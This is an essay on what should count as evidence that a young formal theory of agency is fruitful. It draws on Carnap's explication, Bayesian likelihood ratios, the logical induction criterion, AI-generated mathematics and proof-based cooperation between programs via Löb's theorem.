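# What should count as evidence that a young formal theory of agency is fruitful

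## What fruitfulness means and which theories are being judged

A formal theory of agency is a mathematical account of what agents, goals, beliefs or rational choices are, from which one can prove theorems. An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings to achieve a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The most familiar example is expected utility theory, which economists have long used. In this theory, a rational agent picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average value, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Several younger theories belong to agent foundations, a field in which researchers develop such mathematics in the hope of making advanced AI safe.

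Defenders of the younger theories usually present them as groundwork. The definitions come first, and the results that would justify the effort should follow, perhaps many years later. But funders, students looking for a thesis topic and researchers in neighbouring fields have to judge a theory before most of its results exist. The quality they look for is usually called fruitfulness.

Four recent theories make good test cases, because each already has theorems to its name and none has a settled reputation:

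- Logical induction is about the beliefs of a reasoner with limited computing time. Its authors wanted to make exact what it is to hold sensible probabilities for mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted.
- The theory of program-reading agents is about players who can inspect each other's source code, and who cooperate when they find a proof that the other side will cooperate too. The notion to make exact is rational trust between transparent players.
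- The power-seeking theorems are an attempt to make exact an old suspicion about goals, namely that most of them give an agent reason to gather resources and keep its options open.
- The world-model theorems concern the idea that an agent which copes well with a wide enough range of tasks must contain a model of its surroundings. Here the phrase in need of an exact meaning is "contain a model".

In all four cases a mathematical notion takes the place of a loose everyday one.

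### Carnap's method of explication

The standard account of such replacements comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who calls the procedure explication. In the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, published in Czech as *O explikaci*, Carnap (1950) calls the inexact concept the explicandum and the exact concept that replaces it the explicatum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes explication as a "transformative" kind of analysis, as opposed to the kind that takes a concept apart.

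Explication begins with an informal clarification of the term. Someone who wants to explicate "salt" should first say whether they mean kitchen salt or the much wider class of compounds that chemists call salts. "Sodium chloride" will then do for the kitchen sense. Carnap thought that philosophers routinely skip this step and try to answer questions such as what causality or consciousness is before making clear what they are asking. "What is an agent?" is the same kind of question.

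Because the concept being explicated (the explicandum) is inexact, Carnap thinks we can ask only how satisfactory an explication is, not whether it is correct. He gives four criteria for the new concept (the explicatum). It should be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most of the same cases, though considerable differences are acceptable. It should be exact, with explicit rules of use that fit it into a well-built system of concepts. It should be fruitful. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria permit, so in practice simplicity decides between candidates that are otherwise about equal.

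Carnap's main example is heat. Everyday speech has the concept "warm", which only sorts things, and the comparison "warmer than". Physicists introduced a numerical concept, temperature. When one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is usually higher, so the new concept is similar enough to the old ones. But someone who enters the same mildly heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold, may insist that it was warmer the second time, even though the thermometer shows no change or a slight drop. People say that the visitor is mistaken rather than fault the thermometer, so they already give the scientific concept priority over the everyday one. Carnap points out that physicists could have stayed closer to ordinary usage by ruling that two bodies have the same temperature whenever nobody can feel a difference, but their measurements and laws would have been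 clumsier.

Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements" (quoted in English in Brun 2015, *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*). These statements are laws of nature for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. Temperature, for example, is fruitful because it appears in many important laws, such as the one that relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature.

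Exactness does not guarantee any of this. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests and hoped to find laws connecting the scores with other quantities. They found none and eventually dropped the concept as unfruitful. He thinks physicists would have done the same with temperature, and gone back to using "warmer", if they had been able to measure it but had found no important law in which it occurs. This precedent is awkward for theories of agency because exact definitions, which the psychologists also had, are the only thing such a theory has from the start.

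### The dispute over the criterion

Carnap says little more about fruitfulness than this, although his account depends mostly on it. The philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck complain that he left the criterion underdeveloped. They take a fruitful concept to be one that delivers results that one could not have had otherwise, a reading Koch also cites in *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*. Such a concept must differ somewhere from the one it replaces, since a perfect copy would yield nothing new. But the new concept is also supposed to be similar to the old one. Dutilh Novaes and Reck conclude that the two criteria conflict, and they go as far as calling explication itself paradoxical.

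In another of Carnap's examples, zoologists chose fruitfulness over similarity to the old concept. "Fish" used to mean, roughly, any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists could have defined that class exactly, but they narrowed the term to cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. That class supports many general statements, whereas animals that merely live in water have little else in common. Brun adds that the new concept would have been better even if it had been just as vague as the old one.

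This seems to be a trade-off rather than a paradox. Carnap's criteria are all matters of degree, and as Brun reads him, the explicatum has to replace the explicandum only in the contexts that matter for the purpose at hand, so the fishmonger can go on using the old word. The trade-off is still a hard one for theories of agency. A definition of "agent" that fits only reasoners with unlimited computing power may yield elegant theorems but describe nothing anyone has encountered. If the definition is loosened to include every thermostat and bacterium, it may match the way people talk but support no theorem worth having.

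Koch objects instead that laws and theorems are too narrow a measure, since someone inquiring into justice or knowledge may be after neither. He finds it plausible that fruitfulness is a cluster of criteria, only some of which apply in a given case, and he mentions the philosopher Philip Kitcher's proposal that a fruitful concept provides "answers to significant questions". Brun adds more specific criteria: explanatory power, the ability to predict novel phenomena, and usefulness in deciding practical problems. He sees no reason to assume that fruitfulness in Carnap's sense outranks all of these, and he admits that nobody has exact rules for weighing them against each other. He also observes that most such virtues belong to a whole theory and only by extension to a single concept in it. This fits the present cases well enough, since hardly anyone wants to assess a definition of "agent" apart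 from the theorems and intended uses that come with it.

### Fruitful for what?

If fruitfulness means answering significant questions, it matters whose questions they are. A theory of agency might be fruitful within mathematics. Logical induction, for example, could give logicians and probability theorists new things to prove even if no machine ever reasoned that way. Or a theory might help explain existing systems, such as animals, markets, or trained networks (neural networks whose behaviour comes from optimisation on data or reward rather than explicit design). Agent foundations researchers mostly hope for help in designing safe AI systems. For that purpose, a concept would be useful if engineers could use it to decide which property to require and how to check for it.

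Success at one of these is weak grounds for expecting success at another. Carnap gives a reason why mathematical success in particular does not carry over by itself. Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic contain three undefined terms, "zero", "number" and "successor", and one can derive formulas such as 3 + 2 = 5 from them. But infinitely many structures satisfy the axioms, and nobody could learn from them what "5" means in "I have 5 fingers on my right hand". Gottlob Frege supplied that meaning by defining the numbers in terms of logic that already had a meaning. Carnap concludes that an axiom system without an interpretation is not yet an explication. A theorem about agents also needs an interpretation. Suppose somebody proves that most goals in a formal model favour keeping options open. Before the theorem can be applied to an actual machine, somebody has to say what in the machine corresponds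 to the goals and the options, and whether "most" in the model has anything to do with the goals that training tends to produce.

Two people can agree on every fact about a theory and still disagree about whether it is fruitful, because one has probability theory in mind and the other a product that ships next year. Carnap's approach allows for both views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, different explications of the same concept can exist side by side for different purposes. On the same account, the explicatum (the new concept) should be more fruitful than the explicandum (the concept it replaces). This standard is harder to meet than it may look, because a theory of agency has to improve on ordinary talk of wants and beliefs, which people already use to predict one another's behaviour rather well.

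### Constituents and symptoms

Much of what people cite in favour of a young theory concerns its reception rather than any law or theorem. They say that good researchers have taken it up, that workshops on it fill quickly, and that clever students are excited about it. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is part of fruitfulness itself.

Mark Pinder, whose view Koch presents in order to argue against it, holds that uptake can be part of what makes a concept fruitful. On his view, if two explicata are otherwise equal, the one the relevant community adopts is more fruitful. He does not think uptake is enough on its own, and he leaves open whether it must be actual or only likely. His reason for counting uptake is that, whatever fruitfulness is, a fruitful concept should directly help an inquiry progress. Shared concepts do this by letting researchers build on each other's work, and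 Thomas Kuhn took standardised concepts to be a mark of a mature science.

Koch replies that Pinder conflates the theoretical success of an explication with its practical success. A concept can be a complete theoretical success and still fail to catch on. Koch accepts uptake as a reliable indicator of fruitfulness but denies that it is part of fruitfulness itself.

Koch's division is the more useful of the two for judging young theories. A researcher deciding whether to adopt a theory wants to know what she and her colleagues would get out of it. She learns nothing from hearing that the theory would become more fruitful if they adopted it, and adoption by others interests her only as a hint about what they would gain. Pinder is right that a common vocabulary speeds up research, which on a Carnapian view means the discovery of laws and theorems. But a community can standardise on a concept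 that leads to few of either.

A good theorem or law is therefore part of a theory's fruit, however small, as well as a sign that more will follow, whereas adoption and excitement are only signs. If nothing more follows, one still has the theorem. Even so, adoption by sceptical outsiders may predict later results more accurately than the first few theorems do. Carnap's word "many" also cannot mean a simple count, because any consistent set of axioms, however dull, has infinitely many theorems.

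### When a sign is evidence

The logic of such hints happens to be a subject on which Carnap did some of his best-known work. Scientists often say that an experiment "confirms" a theory, and combining a few apparent truisms about the word leads to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Carnap escaped the absurdity by separating two meanings. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, above some chosen threshold. It confirms the hypothesis incrementally if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. Some of the truisms hold for the one meaning and some for the other, and the trouble came from mixing them. (Carnap later conceded that he had mixed them himself in parts of his first edition.)

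A sign of fruitfulness is evidence in the incremental sense exactly when fruitful theories show it more often than barren ones. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = P(sign | fruitful) / P(sign | barren)

To update on the sign, one multiplies the odds that the theory is fruitful by this ratio. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let one young theory in five be fruitful, and let 80% of the fruitful theories and 40% of the barren ones show some sign, say a following outside the founding group within five years. Out of a hundred theories:

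| | Fruitful | Barren | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the sign | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Lack the sign | 4 | 48 | 52 |

Of the 48 theories that show the sign, 16 are fruitful, so seeing the sign raises the probability that a theory is fruitful from 20% to one third. Calculating with odds gives the same result, since prior odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 give 2 to 4. The sign has confirmed the theory incrementally, but not absolutely for someone whose threshold is one half, because the theory is still twice as likely to be barren as fruitful. Enthusiasts easily slip from "this is a good sign" to "this theory is probably good", which is a different claim.

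The 80% is informative only when compared with the rate among barren theories. If 80% of barren theories also attracted a following, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%, even if nearly every great theory of the past had such a following. In the example, the absence of a following is stronger evidence than its presence, since only 4 of the 52 theories without one are fruitful, a little under 8%. With a rare sign, presence can be the stronger evidence. If 30% of fruitful theories showed the sign and only 3% of barren ones did, its presence would raise the probability from 20% to about 71%, while its absence would lower it only to about 15%. Some yardsticks may therefore be useful mainly for ruling theories out, and others mainly for ruling them in.

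A table like this also treats theories as either fruitful or barren, but fruitfulness comes in degrees and depends on a purpose. The ratio is therefore meaningful only once we fix the purpose and how fruitful a theory must be to count. The same sign may have a high ratio for mathematics and a ratio near 1 for safe design. We also can't always multiply the ratios of several signs together. Two independent signs with a ratio of 2 each would raise the probability in the example to one half. But if outsiders took up the theory only because of the excitement around it, their adoption adds little evidence beyond the excitement itself, and the probability should stay near one third.

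The ratios can also change once people know that others are watching for the sign. If funders begin to reward a following outside the founding group, the founders of barren theories have good reason to organise one through workshops, fellowships and friendly co-authors. If this raises the share of barren theories with such a following from 40% to 60%, the ratio falls to four thirds, and the sign raises the probability that a theory is fruitful to only 25%, instead of 33%.

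## Counting theorems and judging which are nontrivial

The most obvious test of a young formal theory is what anyone has proved with it. The first theorems usually come in the same paper as the definitions, so one can apply this test long before most others, and without running an experiment. A correct proof also stays correct whatever happens to the theory's reputation. No other test is closer to Carnap's own definition of fruitfulness.

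A raw count of theorems is useless because any theorem A implies "A and A", and so on without end, as the philosopher Jamie Tappenden notes in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*. Counting only published theorems hardly helps, because authors choose how to divide their results into theorems. They can state a result once in general form or several times for special cases, and they can give an intermediate step its own name or leave it inside a longer proof.

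### Strong theorems about almost nothing

A count can also mislead when every theorem in it is correct and sounds impressive. Suppose someone proposes to study the functions on an interval that satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^α for all x and y,

where C is a constant and the exponent α is greater than 1. Analysts call this a Hölder condition. For exponents up to 1 it is a useful measure of how smooth a function is, and the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, for example, satisfies it with exponent 1/2. Since a larger exponent is a stricter requirement on nearby points, one might expect exponents above 1 to pick out some especially smooth functions. Theorems about them come easily. Every such function has derivatives of all orders and equals its own Taylor series, and the product of any two is another one.

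These theorems hold because every such function is constant. To see this, take two points at distance d and divide the stretch between them into n equal steps. Over each step the function changes by at most C · (d/n)^α, so over all n steps it changes by at most

n · C · (d/n)^α = C · d^α / n^(α−1).

Because α − 1 is positive, we can make the bound as small as we like by increasing n, so the function has the same value at both points. With C = 1, d = 1 and α = 2, the total change is at most 0.1 for ten steps and at most 0.001 for a thousand.

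A formal theory of agency can have strong theorems and still be worthless, because the strong assumptions that make theorems easy to prove also reduce the number of systems the theorems apply to. If nothing satisfies the theory's definition of an agent, then "every agent has property P" and "no agent has property P" are both true for any P.

Theories of agency run this risk because it is tempting to list every property one would want in an ideal reasoner. One might ask that a reasoner about mathematics be computable, that its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and that it become certain of a true general statement as it sees more instances. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) reports that no reasoner can do all of this. Someone could still prove many theorems about reasoners that do. So the first theorem to look for is an existence theorem,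 preferably with an example less trivial than a constant function.

### What made the Legendre symbol a good definition

Tappenden studies how mathematicians tell good definitions from merely convenient ones. His main example comes from the theory of prime numbers. For two different odd primes p and q, one can ask whether some square number leaves the same remainder as p when divided by q, and then ask the same question with p and q swapped. According to the law of quadratic reciprocity, these seemingly unrelated questions have the same answer unless p and q both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they have opposite answers. For example, both answers are yes for 5 and 11, but only one is yes for 3 and 7, which both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

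The Legendre symbol (n/p) is 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square on division by p, −1 if it does not, and 0 if p divides n. With this symbol the whole law fits on one line:

(p/q) · (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

Tappenden takes seriously the objection that this only moves the case distinctions from the theorem into the definition. He notes that anyone can have a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn by inventing a word for things that are one or the other. Some evidence against the objection came fairly early. Gauss's first proof of the law went through eight cases, and in 1858 Dirichlet used a slight generalisation of the symbol to reduce them to two.

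Better evidence came later, when mathematicians looked for similar laws about cubes and higher powers. Hilbert put the most general law of this kind on his list of central problems. The search ended with a law named after Emil Artin, whose central function reduces to the Legendre symbol in the original case. Tappenden admits that any function is a special case of many more general ones, most of them uninteresting, but he is impressed that this search connected fields that had seemed to have little in common, from the division of circles to elliptic functions. He concludes that the definition was natural, and that this is a mathematical finding rather than a matter of taste.

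The history suggests better measures than a count. A good definition leads to many results that are not restatements of each other, and it helps with problems that people already had. Euler had conjectured quadratic reciprocity decades before Gauss proved it, so Legendre and Dirichlet did not invent the problem to show off the notation.

Another popular measure is whether the proofs need new ideas, but it is easy to misapply. Tappenden quotes a textbook in which Michael Spivak calls Stokes' theorem, a central result of multivariable calculus, trivial. Spivak says this is because mathematicians have defined its terms properly, and adds that the theorem has significant consequences. A theory with good definitions may therefore have easy proofs, because the new idea went into the definitions. An old problem is a useful test of a definition because its difficulty is on record. If good mathematicians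 failed to solve it without the definition, and an easy proof appears with it, the definition supplied the idea they were missing.

Most of this evidence arrives late. Someone judging the symbol in Legendre's lifetime could have seen the shorter statement of the law, but not Dirichlet's proof or Artin's law. Tappenden puts the path from Euler to Artin at nearly 200 years.

Later work can also shift credit for a theorem to a different definition. In school, a prime is a number other than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Number theorists now use another definition, which requires that a prime dividing a product also divide one of the factors. The two definitions agree for ordinary whole numbers. If we also admit multiples of √−5, the number 2 is still prime in the school sense, but it divides 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either factor. Number theorists use the word "prime"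 for the second property because the most significant facts depend on it. The first theorems of a theory of agency might likewise turn out to depend on a neighbouring definition that agrees with the original in the cases people studied first.

### The logical induction criterion

Logical induction is a good theory to try these measures on, because its main paper consists almost entirely of one definition and its consequences. The paper starts from a defect in ordinary probability theory, which requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic anything implies a true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to say what sensible beliefs would be for real reasoners, who haven't had time to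 compute the digit.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Every day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence of a formal language, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n it might publish all theorems of arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. Traders watch the prices and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

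To value a trader's holdings on a given day, one considers every assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. In each of them one adds up the trader's cash and shares. The trader exploits the market if there is a floor below which these totals never fall, on any day and in any of the assignments, but no ceiling. The criterion is then:

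*A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.*

Nobody with limited computing time can make unbounded profit at bounded risk by betting against a logical inductor. This relaxes an older argument for probability theory, which says that a rational person's betting odds should never let a bookmaker win for certain. A bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the person doesn't can do that, so only someone who knew all of logic would meet the older standard. Limiting the bookmaker's computing time lets a computable reasoner meet the standard, and the paper's main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists.

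### How one property follows

A sentence φ and its double negation "not not φ" are true in the same cases, so a sensible reasoner should give them the same price, at least eventually. Let δ be the day's price of "not not φ" minus that day's price of φ. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that each day buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of "not not φ" (or the reverse, if δ is negative).

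1. Each day's trade brings in δ² dollars, since the trader sells δ shares at a price that is higher by δ than the price at which it buys. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, the trader pays 4 cents for a tenth of a share, receives 5 cents for another tenth and keeps 1 cent.
2. The shares cancel out. Both sentences pay the same amount whatever turns out to be true, so the trader can cover what it owes on one with what it receives on the other.
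3. The trader's wealth is therefore the sum of all the δ² so far. It never falls below zero.
4. If δ did not shrink to zero, it would keep returning to at least some fixed size, say 10 cents. Each return would add at least 1 cent, and the trader's wealth would grow without limit.
5. The trader uses the same simple formula every day, so it is efficiently computable. It would exploit the market, which the criterion forbids. Hence δ shrinks to zero.

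One can prove more interesting properties the same way, by finding a flaw in the prices and designing a trader that profits from it. Suppose a fast program prints a new theorem every day, but the proofs appear much later. A trader can buy one share in the day's theorem if it costs less than 90 cents, wait for the proof, and then look for the next underpriced share. It never risks more than 90 cents, and it gains at least 10 cents each time. In a logical inductor, such underpriced shares must therefore run out, so the reasoner learns to trust the program's theorems on the day they appear.

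A full proof has to replace the sharp threshold of 90 cents with a gradual one, because the framework only allows traders whose orders vary continuously with the prices. It has this restriction because a sentence can amount to "my price is below 50 cents". A trader who bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at any price. If the trader's orders vary continuously, there is some price between those where it buys and those where it sells at which it does nothing.

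### Scoring logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties one might want in a reasoner about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that formal versions of ten others follow. The last column of the table gives the earliest proposal they cite for each.

| Property | What it means for the reasoner | Earliest proposal |
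|---|---|---|
| Coherence in the limit | Its probabilities end up logically consistent | 1964 |
| Approximate coherence | It gives two rival claims probabilities that sum to at most 1 before it can settle either | 1950 |
| Statistical patterns | It gives a far-off digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7 | 1967 |
| Calibration | About 30% of the claims to which it gives 30% are true | Pascal |
| Non-dogmatism | It is never stuck at certainty without a proof | 1962 (Carnap) |
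| Uniform non-dogmatism | It gives some probability to a whole infinite set of consistent axioms, such as those of arithmetic | 2012 |
| Universal inductivity | With enough time it predicts as well as a certain ideal, uncomputable predictor | none given |
| Approximate Bayesianism | It has conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | none given |
| Introspection | It knows what it believes | 1962 |
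| Self-trust | It expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones | 1902 |

This is a strong result for a single definition. The ten properties are quite different from each other, and eight of them were goals before the theory existed, so those were not made up to suit it. The result is still weaker than solving an old problem in the ordinary sense. Euler's conjecture had a fixed wording, whereas most of these goals were informal, and Garrabrant and colleagues chose the exact versions they proved. They say it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, and that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well their algorithm achieves some of the properties.

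The theory also contained new ideas, though it is hard to say how many. Researchers had used betting markets to build learning algorithms before 2016. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Nate Soares (2016) traces the theory to two earlier papers from his group. One gave a method that respected logical relations between claims, and the other gave a method that picked up statistical regularities such as the frequencies of digits. Soares, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, finds neither paper particularly compelling on its own. The group was surprised that the simple methods for the two tasks did not fit together, and trying to combine their advantages led to the criterion.

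A raw count of theorems would have overstated how much the paper achieved. The appendix contains separate proofs of the result about printed theorems for single sentences, for weighted combinations of sentences and for expected values. All three versions are useful, but they share one basic idea.

### What the criterion leaves out

The proof about double negation gives no date by which the two prices must agree. A gap of 10 cents that lasted a million days would earn the trader only a finite sum, so the criterion allows it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, so no finite record of a reasoner's beliefs could show that the reasoner violates the criterion.

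They give some bounds on how fast their algorithm converges, but they call these poor and describe the whole account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Efficiency is one of the five properties on their list that they do not claim. Another is the ability to choose which questions are worth thinking about, which a decision maker would need. Soares writes that the group wanted to start from ideal reasoners that no computer can run and work inwards from there, and was not looking for practical algorithms.

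That is a reasonable plan for a mathematical theory, and a judge who cares about mathematics can rate it highly. The omission matters much more to someone designing a safe machine, because a guarantee about the limit implies nothing about a machine that will run for ten years.

This work has led to other theorems since 2016. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) mostly restates the criterion in a shorter form and adds that the exact limit on the traders' computing time is not crucial. In the same year Vanessa Kosoy adapted the market construction to forecasting ordinary observations with only partial models of their source. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach to decisions. Their agent faces one choice after another and considers every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn a high reward. It must test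 each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that yield the rewards they predict. The three prove that such an agent learns to value lotteries at their average payoff, including lotteries on digits that are merely hard to compute, and they work out which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against each other.

These results count in the theory's favour, since they go beyond the founding paper and the last takes up a problem that paper left open. But Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer replaced the market with hypotheses that compete to give advice, keeping the technique of testing a reasoner against every efficient strategy. The definition of a logical inductor may turn out to be a first version of something more useful, as the school definition of a prime was. The new guarantees also hold only in the long run.

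### When machines write the proofs

Until recently, a theorem was evidence not only that a result was true but also that a capable person had thought the definitions worth months of work, and barren theories seldom attract much work of that kind. This has begun to change. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in a post entitled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

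The size of the release depends on whether one counts the 722 manuscripts or the 372 families they form. A family can contain consequences of the main result or alternative proofs of it. Not all the manuscripts are correct. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected two others, and reports that OpenAI revised 14 more.

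Computers can catch such errors if someone translates the proof into a language like Lean, in which a program checks every step. About 42% of the main results had such a translation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But the check covers only what the Lean code states. OpenAI had released a Lean proof with its earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the code does not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code solves the problem. A theorem about agents also needs an interpretation, which a computer cannot check.

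A count of theorems is weaker evidence now that proofs are easier to produce, because barren theories can have theorems too. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 95% of fruitful theories and 80% of barren ones soon have a long list of machine-checked theorems. If one theory in five is fruitful, seeing such a list raises the probability that a theory is fruitful from 20% to only about 23%. The lack of a list would lower it to about 6%, so the count would still help to rule theories out. The theorems of 2016 are still as strong as evidence, because people had to find them without machine help.

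Old problems keep more of their value as a test, provided the failures are also reported. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. According to Infobae, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to release the unsolved problems as well. For similar reasons, Epoch AI (*About FrontierMath*) maintains a fixed set of open problems, sorted by mathematicians according to significance, to have a "denominator" for such successes.

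It also matters who posed the problem. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions. Supporters of a theory of agency could likewise, without being dishonest, let a machine prove whatever it can and then describe the theorems as answers. A solved problem is therefore good evidence only if someone outside the theory wrote it down beforehand.

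It has become harder to judge whether a proof contains new ideas. The Hindustan Times describes many of the recent papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable to human readers. After OpenAI released an earlier batch of ten results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent literature without citing them properly. Specialists needed several days of reading to discover this, and few theories of agency are likely to get that much attention.

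The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), fears that AI will "flatten" a problem before the research project around it can reach its full potential. Gauss, for example, found eight proofs of quadratic reciprocity and thought the search for new proofs as important as the discovery of the law. That search eventually led to Artin's reciprocity law. If a machine had delivered a correct but unreadable proof in 1800, mathematicians might have had less reason to look for better concepts.

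Machine provers could also provide a better measure. One could give the same prover the same list of old problems with and without a theory's definitions, and compare how many it solves and how long its proofs are. Dirichlet's reduction of eight cases to two was a similar comparison. Such a test would come close to Carnap's standard that a new concept must be more fruitful than the one it replaces. The experimenter would have to make sure that the prover had not already learned the definitions in training. For theories of agency, compiling the list would be harder, because most of the old questions about rational belief and choice, like the wishes in the table above, are not yet worded exactly enough for a machine prover to work on.

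## Consequences that informed people did not expect

Researchers developing a formal theory usually know some of the theorems they want, and they can adjust their axioms until those theorems follow. A long list of such theorems shows that the researchers are competent, but the results only reflect what they built into the axioms. It is much harder to design a theory to imply something they would have bet was false. When a theory does imply such a result, and the proof is correct, they have learned something from their own definitions.

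A consequence is surprising to the extent that informed people would have given it a low probability after hearing the definitions and assumptions but before seeing the derivation. The definition refers to people because every theorem follows from the axioms, so none would surprise a reasoner with unlimited time. A consequence can be surprising even if people hoped for it. Most of the properties of logical induction were old goals, for example, but a researcher could want all ten and still doubt that a single criterion would imply them.

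Surprising consequences are probably rare even among good theories. Famous examples include Turing's proof that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, and Shannon's proof that a noisy line can carry messages at a fixed rate almost without error. If such consequences are rare, finding one should change our estimate of a theory's fruitfulness more than finding none, as with the rare sign in the earlier example. But surprise can also count against a theory. If a definition of rational choice implied that rational people burn their savings, we should drop the definition. A surprising result is a good sign only if people who have checked the proof still want to keep the definitions.

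To apply this test, one has to decide whose expectations count, find out what they were before hindsight changed them, and separate surprise at the result from surprise at the assumptions. The theory of program-reading agents is a good case because some people wrote down what they and others had expected.

### Two programs that wait for each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect when they play only once and have no reputation to lose.

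Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before choosing. Game theorists have long known that programs can cooperate here if each one cooperates when the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls such a program CliqueBot. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can exploit either of them. But if someone adds a comment to one copy, both defect.

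Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written. Their FairBot searches for a proof, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

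The outcome is less clear when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. To prove this, each seems to need a proof about what the other can prove about it, and so on without end. It therefore looks as if both proof searches must fail and both programs must defect.

In fact they cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable from the axioms of arithmetic". Löb's theorem is then:

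*If arithmetic proves □P → P, then arithmetic proves P.*

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in arithmetic, then P is true" only for those P that it can already prove. The condition is therefore not harmless, even though we all believe that provable statements are true.

For the two FairBots, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, because that is half of what P says.
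2. Each program cooperates when it finds such a proof, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the text of the two programs and simple facts about proofs, so one can carry them out within arithmetic. Arithmetic therefore proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P. The programs find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress of "I prove that you prove that I prove" because its proof uses a single sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then P". Suppose Ψ is provable. Then arithmetic also proves that Ψ is provable, since the proof can be checked in arithmetic, and combining the two gives a proof of P. By the condition of the theorem, P is then true. So if Ψ is provable, P is true, which is Ψ itself. This proves Ψ, so Ψ is provable, and P follows.

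The same argument does not show that both programs defect. A FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, but a proof of defection would not make it do anything, so only cooperation is self-fulfilling for these programs.

### Programs with limited time

FairBot as described could search forever, so no real computer can run it. A version for real machines searches only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. This makes the regress argument seem stronger, because an endless chain of reasoning can't fit into k characters.

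Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that two such programs still cooperate once k is large enough. He replaced □P by □ₙP, which means that P has a proof of at most n characters. In somewhat simplified form, his theorem covers any statement p(k) about a number k:

*If arithmetic proves, for every k, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some threshold it proves p(k) for every k above the threshold.*

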